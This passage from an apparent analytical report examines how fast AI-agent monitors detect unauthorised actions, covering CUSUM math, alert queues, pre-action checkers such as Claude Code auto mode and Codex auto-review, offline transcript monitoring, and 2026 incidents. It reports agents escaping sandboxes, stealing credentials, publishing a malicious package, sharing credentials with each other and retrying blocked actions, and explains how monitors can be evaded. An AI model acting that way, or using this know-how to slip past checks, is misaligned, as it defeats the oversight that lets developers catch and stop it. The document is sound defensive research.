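The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Normal behaviour pushes the score down on average, and a violation pushes it up. The score never falls below zero, so an agent cannot use hours of good behaviour to offset a later violation.

Suppose the network refuses 1% of a normal agent's actions and 8% of the actions of an agent that is probing for a way out. Each refusal adds ln 8, or 2.08, to the score, and every other action subtracts 0.07. With a threshold of 13.8, seven refusals almost in a row trigger the alert. If the refusals are spread out at the 8% rate, the score climbs by just under 0.1 per action on average, and the alert takes about 140 actions.

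That average climb is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two patterns. It measures how much information one action carries about which pattern it came from, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Xie and colleagues give the resulting limit. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

delay in actions ≈ ln(mean number of actions between false alarms) ÷ (nats per action).

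Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become ever rarer. He judged each method by its worst-case delay because no method is the fastest for every moment of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains in a review of his work.

With one false alarm per million actions and 0.1 nats of information per action, the delay is 13.8 ÷ 0.1, or about 138 actions. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute takes them in about 14 minutes. The table varies the information per action and keeps the false-alarm rate and the agent's pace fixed. All its inputs are invented.

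| Information per action | Average delay in actions | Time at 10 actions a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 14 | 1.4 minutes |
| 0.1 nats | 138 | 14 minutes |
| 0.01 nats | 1,382 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.001 nats | 13,816 | 23 hours |

At one false alarm per million actions, a single agent triggers a false alarm every 69 days, but a fleet of 1,000 agents taking 10,000 actions a minute triggers one every 100 minutes. Stricter thresholds add little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average number of actions between false alarms. Cutting the fleet's false alarms to one a month, 432 times fewer, lengthens the delay from 14 minutes to 20. Halving the information per action at the original threshold doubles the delay to 28 minutes. A monitoring team therefore gains more from recording something that separates good behaviour from bad than from fine-tuning its threshold.

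Settings from related fields don't suit the monitoring of agents. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model's text starts to depart from the facts, and treats one false alarm per 100 tokens (fragments of text) as a standard setting. One false alarm per 100 actions would mean 100 false alarms a minute for the fleet of 1,000 agents.

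### Where the formula fails

The figure of 138 actions is a best case because it assumes the monitor knows both patterns exactly. A monitoring team can estimate normal behaviour from past runs, but it has few examples of violations, and the next violation may look different from those.

Some recent systems avoid the problem by learning what normal runs look like and scoring departures from them. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a CUSUM on an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots. They combined six signals per step, including the amount of text the model wrote, how often it announced a new approach, and how unusual the next screen was. They set the threshold on successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of them would trigger a false alarm. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks. The monitor caught 42% of those failures, at a median of 31 steps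 before the run ended, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. An alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% of the failures.

These were failures to complete a task, not unauthorised actions. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alert would also satisfy it. A 6.6% rate per run would also be hard to manage in a large deployment, where it would mean 66 false alarms for every 1,000 successful runs. The agent did not try to evade the monitor. An evasive agent can, in effect, push the information per action towards zero by using a permitted account, at its usual pace, for an unauthorised purpose. As the information per action approaches zero, the delay given by the formula grows without limit.

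Normal behaviour also differs from one deployment to the next. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM monitors on 2,823 agent runs. A monitor fitted to one model and moved to another did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Once refitted on healthy runs of the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. A company that switches its agents to a new model may therefore have no useful monitor until it has collected enough normal runs to refit the old one.

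*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compares limits fixed during an initial period with limits that a monitor keeps recalculating from recent observations. Recalculated limits suit a system whose normal behaviour drifts. But an agent that oversteps its permissions a little further each week could gradually shift those limits, so a team that uses them has reason to keep a fixed reference as well.

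The formula also assumes that the bad behaviour continues until the alert, but many failures end sooner. Dubey also tried his monitors on a public collection of agent runs in which 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their start. His main monitor detected none of these, and about half of the failures that lasted nine steps or more. In another collection, which labels runs as safe or unsafe, the monitor detected 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privilege than it should have, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

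The extreme case is a single decisive action, such as uploading a customer database. If normal agents never do this, a simple rule can flag it immediately and CUSUM adds nothing. If they do it regularly, one upload provides too little information to trigger any statistical alarm.

An agent's actions also depend on one another. An agent that retries the same refused connection ten times provides roughly one piece of evidence, but the simple score counts it ten times and may raise a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each output depends on the ones before it, and allowing for behaviour that keeps changing after the violation starts. This is closer to how agents work, but it requires a model of whole sequences, which takes more data to fit.

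Finally, an agent's speed should affect how many minutes detection takes, but not whether the monitor works. Some monitors fail this test because their score fades with clock time rather than with the number of actions. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied monitors of this kind, with a score that halved every 150 seconds. He replayed 20 recorded coding runs with different pauses between actions. With pauses of up to a second, the monitor was in almost constant alarm, and with pauses of 150 seconds or more, it never went off. A CUSUM that counts actions gave identical alerts at every pace. In a separate test, he measured a median of 1.53 seconds between the actions of a small, fast model. At that pace, 138 actions take three and a half minutes instead of 14.

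A different sequential test controls the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however long it lasts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) outlines a version from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025). After each step, a second model scores the run so far. The monitor divides the probability of those scores in an unsuccessful run by their probability in a successful one, and raises an alert once the ratio passes 1/α. If the probabilities are right, the chance that a successful run ever triggers an alert is at most α, so 1,000 successful runs at α = 1% produce at most ten false alarms on average.

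However, the ratio has no floor, so a run that goes well for hours can drive it far below one. Later evidence of a violation must then raise it back to one before it can start building towards an alarm. CUSUM should usually detect the violation sooner in long runs that go wrong late.

### Waiting for a person

False alarms delay detection because analysts must review them in the same queue as real alerts. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and uncovered three incidents, comprising six runs. If a monitor flagged all six runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, an analyst would face 147 alerts. An analyst who read them in random order, at half an hour each, would get through about 20 false alarms in ten hours before reaching a real alert.

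When alerts keep coming, the wait depends heavily on how busy the staff already are. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and handling times vary widely, an alert waits on average

handling time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of time the analyst is busy. Suppose that one analyst is always on duty and needs 30 minutes per alert. The fleet of 1,000 agents, with its false alarm every 100 minutes, keeps the analyst busy 30% of the time, and an alert waits 13 minutes. With 3,000 agents the analyst is busy 90% of the time and the wait is four and a half hours. Beyond about 3,300 agents, the queue grows without end.

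A stricter threshold can prevent this. If the firm with 3,000 agents allows one false alarm per three million actions instead of one per million, the monitor needs about 11 more actions, or one extra minute, but the queue shrinks back to 13 minutes. A threshold that slows the monitor can therefore give the shortest total latency.

Agents seem to be adding to these queues already. The 2026 Threat Hunting Report from CrowdStrike, a security firm, says that detections triggered by AI agents now produce 2.5 times as many leads for the firm's analysts as manual activity does, and that this makes malicious activity harder to pick out. If the 1,000-agent example had 2.5 times as many alerts, the average wait would rise from 13 minutes to an hour and a half.

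The formula does not account for wrong triage decisions. OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep of 27 June to an evaluation and let it continue. They had triaged the alert quickly but wrongly, so the latency kept growing until another alert. If analysts recognise a serious alert only half the time, an intrusion needs two alerts on average before it is detected, and the time between them counts towards the latency.

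### How short the delay has to be

A delay matters because of what the agent can do in the meantime. The security writer Winn Schwartau put this as a condition: a system is secure if its protection holds for longer than detection and response take together,

protection time > detection time + response time.

His example is a jewellery shop where a hammer breaks the window at once. The protection time is zero, so the robbers have as long as the alarm and the police take to react. He advises assuming zero for computer networks as well, because nobody can measure how long their defences would hold. An intruder then has as long as detection and response take together, and the firm should ask how much damage the intruder could do in that time.

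Schwartau divides response into notifying someone, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. In his example, a network tool detects an attack in 10 seconds and the response takes nine minutes. He says notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

The Hugging Face intrusion provides a measured protection time for one kind of harm. The agents needed at most 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI later took five and a half hours to begin shutting the evaluation down, so to begin before the agents gained that access, it would have needed an alert within seven and a half hours of the first command on Hugging Face's machines. The alert came about eight days after that command.

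On paper, several of the designs above would have met the condition. Monitoring an agent action by action would identify an unauthorised action after about an hour: five minutes for the record, 14 for the evidence, 13 in the queue and 30 for the analyst to reach a conclusion. Even with OpenAI's slow response, that leaves more than six hours to spare. A review that waits for a 34-hour run to end fails the condition however good the monitor is, and so does a weekly scan.

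There was other harm besides administrator access. OpenAI reports that an agent obtained production credentials from Hugging Face before any agent had run a command there. It did so by publishing a dataset file that made a worker machine return its own settings. The protection time for those credentials was close to zero. A firm has to apply the condition separately to each thing it wants to protect, because an hour's delay may be short enough for one and too long for another.

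Human intruders, some of them helped by AI, leave even less time. Security firms measure breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks reports that its fastest cases went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, four times as fast as the year before. In many intrusions, one group breaks in and passes the access to another. Kutscher reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

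These figures measure different events, and none measures an agent acting on its own. The 13 hours at Hugging Face ended with control of several clusters, which comes much later than breakout. But if agents come to move as fast as these intruders, the one-hour design would be too slow for an average breakout of 29 minutes. Record and evidence alone would take 19 of those minutes, leaving ten for a person to understand the alert and stop the agent. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike describes, data theft began within four minutes of first access, before an average CloudTrail entry would have arrived. No monitor that depends on that log could have prevented the theft. Prevention would have required a check that runs before the action or limits on what the account can reach.

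## Can an unauthorised action be stopped before it takes effect?

A check that runs before each action can stop many unauthorised actions, but far from all. Anthropic and OpenAI both build such checks into their coding agents, and in the companies' own tests the checks stopped 83% to 99% of dangerous actions. In an independent test where users had not specified what the agent could act on, the same checks allowed more than half of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised.

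### How a blocking check works

Every tool call passes through the harness, which can hold the call until it is approved or rejected. For example, if a programmer asks a coding agent to clear out old test files and the agent requests a command that deletes a folder on a shared server, the harness can hold that command before it runs.

The harness first applies fixed rules, which settle the clear cases almost instantly. They might allow the agent to read any file in the project and forbid any command that switches off logging. The deletion matches neither rule, so the harness passes it to a fast classifier, a model that answers only "allow" or "block". The firm has tuned this classifier to block uncertain cases, and it flags the deletion. A slower model then reasons about whether the programmer wanted the folder deleted and whether anyone could restore it, and a person decides if this is still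 unclear.

The harness then either runs the command or refuses it and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try another approach. In a high-risk setting, a refusal can also end the task. The harness also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives, for instance because the checking model times out. Claude Code refuses the action in that case, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* guide.

### Claude Code's auto mode

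Claude Code follows this pattern when it runs in auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, search them and edit those in the project folder without the classifier's approval, but needs it for shell commands, web requests and most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that the agent cannot use it to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Such persuasion is how Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic removes the results because a file or web page can contain planted instructions.

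Adding the slow stage reduces false refusals but lets more unauthorised actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the share of missed actions rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts at data theft. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for both stages on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

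Few human reviewers stay careful for long, though a careful one would probably have a miss rate below 17%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but real users still approve 97% of the requests they get.

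Misses matter more when an agent can try again. If each variant of a blocked action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 84% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a classifier that blocks one variant will often block the next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code then refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, so the limit on retries is weakest in these runs.

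### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without auto-review, it would have interrupted someone for approval all 720 times.

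The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. Unlike auto mode's classifier, it also receives the results of earlier commands, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. In tests, it refused 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions. In a third test, it refused at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful runs. These figures are not comparable with those for auto mode, because the two companies used different test cases.

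Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review never examines its actions. The second risk depends on what the sandbox can reach. OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026 through a package server they had permission to use, and a check at the boundary could easily treat such traffic as routine.

### When nobody has said what is allowed

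In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and compared its actions with a list of what it was allowed to change. The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also refused 10% to 37% of the authorised actions. No checker refused out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than authorised ones.

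The results are much worse than the companies' own partly because the cases were different. The planted commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous. Here, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any command result, such as that users may delete only their own files. Arguably, no checker could have known such a rule, but Anthropic designed auto mode to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised. Its examples of what the classifier should block include cancelling a job on a guess and deleting a batch of branches after a vague request. On tasks of this kind, the classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions.

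Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the scope stated | Authorised actions refused | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% of 24 | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% of 84 | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 20% | 29% | 2% |

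The first column differs slightly from the live results because the checkers can give different verdicts on the same action. Some of Codex's remaining misses were actions it had itself rated as poorly authorised. In one run, it approved 16 of these, mostly because it rated their impact as limited.

Using a stronger model as the checker helped much less than stating the scope. Codex missed 77 of 84 unauthorised actions with its usual checker and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model returned no verdict on any of the 197 doubtful cases it received. Claude Code blocks an action when there is no verdict. False refusals in a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

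The added sentence stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 repeat runs with that sentence included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Stating the scope is probably the easiest improvement available. However, Yang and colleagues wrote their instructions from the answer key, so real instructions will have gaps that these did not. A stated limit can also disappear during a long run, when the harness condenses older messages to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write the limit as a fixed rule.

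### A check for evaluations and training

Auto mode and auto-review were not running in the evaluations that led to the 2026 intrusions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower check that the company built for such evaluations in August. A classifier checks in real time for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape from it, and unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, the call does not run, the task ends and a person gets an alert.

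Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training, to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. A model in training learns to repeat whatever earns a good score, so if a blocked escape lowers its score, it may learn to get escapes past the classifier instead of learning not to attempt them. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks while it built the classifier, and at the end of August some high-risk training environments were still waiting for an updated version. Anthropic published no error rate or added delay for either classifier with its announcement.

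### Replaying the 2026 incidents

Both companies have run their checks over transcripts of the intrusions to see what the checks would have stopped. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but gave no percentage. It also tested two safeguards from its commercial products on the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two.

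Auto mode would have refused 66% of Claude's actions in the run that put a malicious package on PyPI, and 55% in the run against a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It would have refused only 7% in the third incident, which involved an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that this run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to permit.

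OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or what share of the actions would have been flagged. The share matters because an attack that needs many steps fails if the check stops any step the agent cannot replace, and a higher share makes that more likely.

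These replays are weaker evidence than they may appear. Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents to catch this very behaviour, so their success is unsurprising. Auto mode and the cyber classifiers are a fairer test, since Anthropic had designed them for other purposes. However, a replay of known intrusions cannot show how often a check would have stopped legitimate work. The cyber classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, while still reading the instructions, because these described a hacking exercise. They would therefore have blocked the evaluations altogether, and the intrusions with them. Even when Anthropic scored only the actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before Claude reached the internet.

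A recorded transcript also can't show what would have happened after the check refused an action, because the agent would have done something else next. Anthropic tried to find out by restarting its models from the point of refusal. The model behind the PyPI upload often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while the one that had attacked the company with the shared name generally left the company alone. Anthropic calls these trials limited, and does not know how often the first model would eventually have got round the check.

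A forward test avoids these problems. The developers finish the check first, and outsiders then test it on attacks that were not used to build it. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against some of them, and Apollo tested it again on a set that Anthropic had never had. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

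Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested live agents against planted instructions in work that Anthropic commissioned. Auto-review cut the share of successful attacks on an OpenAI model from 19% to 5.8%. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so that result is little evidence of how well the check works. Neither test involved an agent that set out on its own to break into something, as the agents did in 2026.

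### The cost in time

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had reached its 1,816th action before it discovered the real company's system, so a run of 2,000 tool calls is a realistic example. If every call waits half a second for a check, the checks add 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If a fast classifier instead checks every call in 25 milliseconds and only one call in twenty also needs the half-second check, the fast checks take 50 seconds and the 100 slow ones take another 50. This reduces the total delay by 15 minutes, to under two minutes.

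Measured times suggest that these figures are realistic for a well-built system. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) has a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time. *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 0.6 seconds to check each call, which came to 7% of total task time in its tests. The model in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes 1.2 seconds per decision, but it handles only 3.1% of cases because simpler checks settle the rest. This cuts the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

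Other designs are much slower. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work, partly because it writes a reason and, when needed, a question for the user. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the requests that running programs make to the operating system. It lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds with only about eight model decisions per task, so each decision added roughly six seconds.

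Human review is even slower. If a person needed five minutes for each of the 100 doubtful calls, the run would be delayed by more than eight hours. Human approval is practical only when the rate of interruptions is closer to Codex's three in 10,000 actions.

### Should every action wait for a check?

Some harm is done as soon as an action runs, as when Hugging Face's production credentials were stolen, so there is a case for checking every action first. Exemptions also create gaps. In one Claude Code setting, the agent writes a program that makes many tool calls, and the classifier checks the program once but doesn't check the calls it makes.

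Added delay matters little in long runs, since even the 17 minutes added without a fast classifier are less than 3% of a ten-hour run. False refusals are a bigger problem. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, a run of 2,000 harmless calls would have eight false refusals, or 170 with the fast stage alone. The agent can usually read the reason for a refusal and try something else. But at 0.4%, a run would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 5,000 calls on average from false refusals alone. Very long runs therefore need either fewer false refusals or someone available to answer.

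Harm that no single call reveals is harder to stop, such as when an agent reads a customer file and later sends a message. Auto mode and auto-review both reduce this problem by also giving the checker the earlier tool calls. The results of those calls can matter just as much. When an agent cancels a job by its number, only an earlier result may show whose job it is. In a test that Yang and colleagues ran with ten model settings, checkers that knew the rules but not the results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. Anthropic withholds results from its checker to defend against planted instructions, but this makes such out-of-scope actions harder to catch.

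Even one agent's complete transcript is not enough when several agents contribute to the harm. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the shared message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. A checker that follows one agent would have had only part of that sequence. It could still refuse the use of a credential that the user never supplied, wherever the agent got it. When no single step reveals the problem, an operator needs later reviews that compare transcripts across agents.

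Finally, evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if a classifier blocks the hacking. Anthropic does not use its cyber classifiers or auto mode in these evaluations because they flag too much. Its August classifier is a reasonable solution, since it lets the model attack the practice target and blocks only attempts to get beyond the exercise.

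Stopping an unauthorised action during a test requires someone to define which systems are in scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did this. Anthropic now asks outside testers to include the scope in every prompt and to give it to a monitor that ends the run at the first violation. It also wants prompts to instruct the agent not to use the internet, rather than state that it has no internet access, because that statement can turn out to be false. Where a test needs real internet access, as AISI's did, the monitor has to distinguish permitted sites from forbidden ones, which is harder than detecting any connection.

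A false alarm also does more damage when it ends a run than when it blocks one call. In the last hour of a 34-hour evaluation, ending the run wastes more than a day of work. Test teams therefore have a reason to make the classifier less sensitive, which lets more real violations through.

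## How quickly can review after the action find a violation?

In the fastest after-the-fact review that a developer has described, a monitor reads the agent's transcript within 30 minutes of the end of the run. Searching stored transcripts can also be quick once the search starts. Anthropic took about a day to find three intrusions among some 141,000 runs, though the intrusions were months old by then. Such reviews don't delay the agent, and a false alarm wastes half an hour of an analyst's time rather than a day of the agent's work. The number of violations they find depends mainly on which transcripts the monitor reads and how many of its flags reach a person.

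### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in March. When a coding agent finishes a session, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole transcript: the messages from users and developers, the agent's replies and chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. If it finds any, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff. Staff see only the sessions it flags, so most of their colleagues' work stays private.

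In five months, the system read tens of millions of sessions. No session from real use reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as a model coherently pursuing a hidden scheme. About 1,000 sessions reached the moderate level, or about 46 a week, few enough for a small team to investigate each one. Many of these occurred because staff had deliberately provoked the agent as a test. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

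The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups. If the same share of sessions went unmonitored, a gap of 0.1% would leave 30,000 of 30 million sessions unread. The larger gap was outside coding, because the Hugging Face intrusion began in an evaluation, where this monitor did not run.

OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence what share of violations the monitor catches in real traffic. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported on their own, along with others that nobody had noticed. But employees tend to report conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to recognise. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

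### Would it have caught the Hugging Face intrusion?

After July, OpenAI extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.

The new half-hour goal covers the time from the monitor's flag to the notification, whereas the half-hour figure from March covers the time from the end of a session to its review. If OpenAI achieves both, staff will hear of a violation within an hour of the session's end. OpenAI would have needed an alert within seven and a half hours of its agents' first command at Hugging Face to start a shutdown before they gained administrator-level access there. A review after the session could have met that deadline only if the session had ended within six and a half hours of that command. For longer sessions, the monitor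 has to read transcripts as they are being written.

OpenAI states that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it gives no test result to support this. It reports no number of replayed transcripts, no false-alarm rate and no time for the page. The order of events still makes the claim plausible. A page more than a day before the first data extraction would have gone out before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then, the monitor would have had more than 52 hours of forbidden activity to flag. Agents had started a new message board on the afternoon of 8 July, and on 9 July two of them had gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes.

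However, a page could have met OpenAI's description and still have come too late to prevent the first intrusion into an outside system. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran code inside another organisation's application, hosted by the cloud company Modal. The latest page consistent with OpenAI's statement would have gone out 20 hours later. OpenAI's claim therefore covers only the breach of Hugging Face.

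### Anthropic's offline monitors

Anthropic calls review after the action "offline monitoring". Its April 2026 risk report describes two monitors, both built on Claude, that check internal use of its models. One reads only what the agent wrote in a given step, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and the earlier part of the run. The second monitor has more context for judging an action but much more text to read, and Anthropic applies it mostly to samples.

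The shares below come from the company's August risk report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | The agent's output | All |
| Other steps with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The agent's output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
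| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything that the output-only monitor flagged | Prompt and output | All |

Anthropic samples individual steps rather than whole runs, so the monitor has several chances to read part of a long run. If a run contains ten tool calls from the 25% row, the monitor reads at least one of them 94% of the time. About half of all text from agent harnesses passes through the fuller monitor at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on that report.

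The monitors look for deception, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to make agents harder to observe and serious departures from what the user wanted. In April, the fuller monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags as likely false alarms and summarised the rest for researchers, who read about 50 transcripts a week in full. OpenAI has a similar number of moderate alerts, at 46 a week. At both companies, only a few dozen cases a week reach a person out of a very large volume of agent activity, so the filters have to be very strict.

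Strict filters also discard real violations. Anthropic tested its second stage by hiding five transcripts from an attack exercise in a day of ordinary traffic, and researchers received four of them. In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but neither flag reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. According to thezvi's reading of the figures, by August the second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true violations.

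Anthropic's April description doesn't include how long a flagged transcript waits before someone reads it. At fifty transcripts a week, the wait could be hours or several days. Anthropic has published estimates of what its monitors catch, but not of how quickly staff learn of it. OpenAI has published its speed, but no miss rate for real traffic.

Outside assessments have not yet filled these gaps. METR examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 for its Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the monitors had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and it gives no coverage or delay figures for any of the four companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers do not disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI's 99.9% applies to coding, and Anthropic's percentages apply to particular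 kinds of traffic. Neither company has said how much of its total agent activity these categories make up.

Anthropic's problems started in areas that its offline monitors did not cover. In April, those monitors did not cover training or most evaluations. Separate monitors for training reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. For evaluations, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

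It had also used monitors to review transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox software, it found no agent that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that staff had misconfigured several sandboxes, errors that nobody had been looking for when the evaluations ran. Models had exploited these errors, but without compromising anything outside the sandboxes.

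### Searching stored transcripts

A retrospective scan can look for things nobody thought to check at the time. Its weakness is that it misses violations in transcripts left out of the search. In July, Anthropic wanted to disclose any intrusions quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, to cover hacking evaluations where Claude might have reached the internet. The search produced the set of roughly 141,000 transcripts and the first three incidents, but missed a batch of transcripts that belonged in the set.

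The public could not tell from the number how complete the search had been. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The search had missed the batch containing the January incident, so there were more than three.

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. It included every transcript from the company's Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, from subagents (agents started by other agents), and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage, the filter for signs of internet access, left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read.

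If, for example, one copy of a model took a minute to read a transcript and 10,000 copies worked in parallel, reading all 481 million transcripts would take 33 days. Reading the 9.2 million left after the first stage would take about 15 hours. Human review would still be the slowest step. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have to check 9,200 transcripts, which would take one person more than two years at half an hour each. A scan of this size therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms or another round of automated filtering.

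The wide scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is some evidence that it works, but four cases are a small test. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also easy for this filter to catch, because they all involved internet access.

Scans can also show changes that are not visible in any single transcript. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs, including the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. In one training run, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often as training went on. They sent each other unauthorised messages at a roughly constant rate, but serious cases, such as passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have shown nothing unusual. If OpenAI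 had run the same analysis during training, it might have had a warning before the July evaluations.

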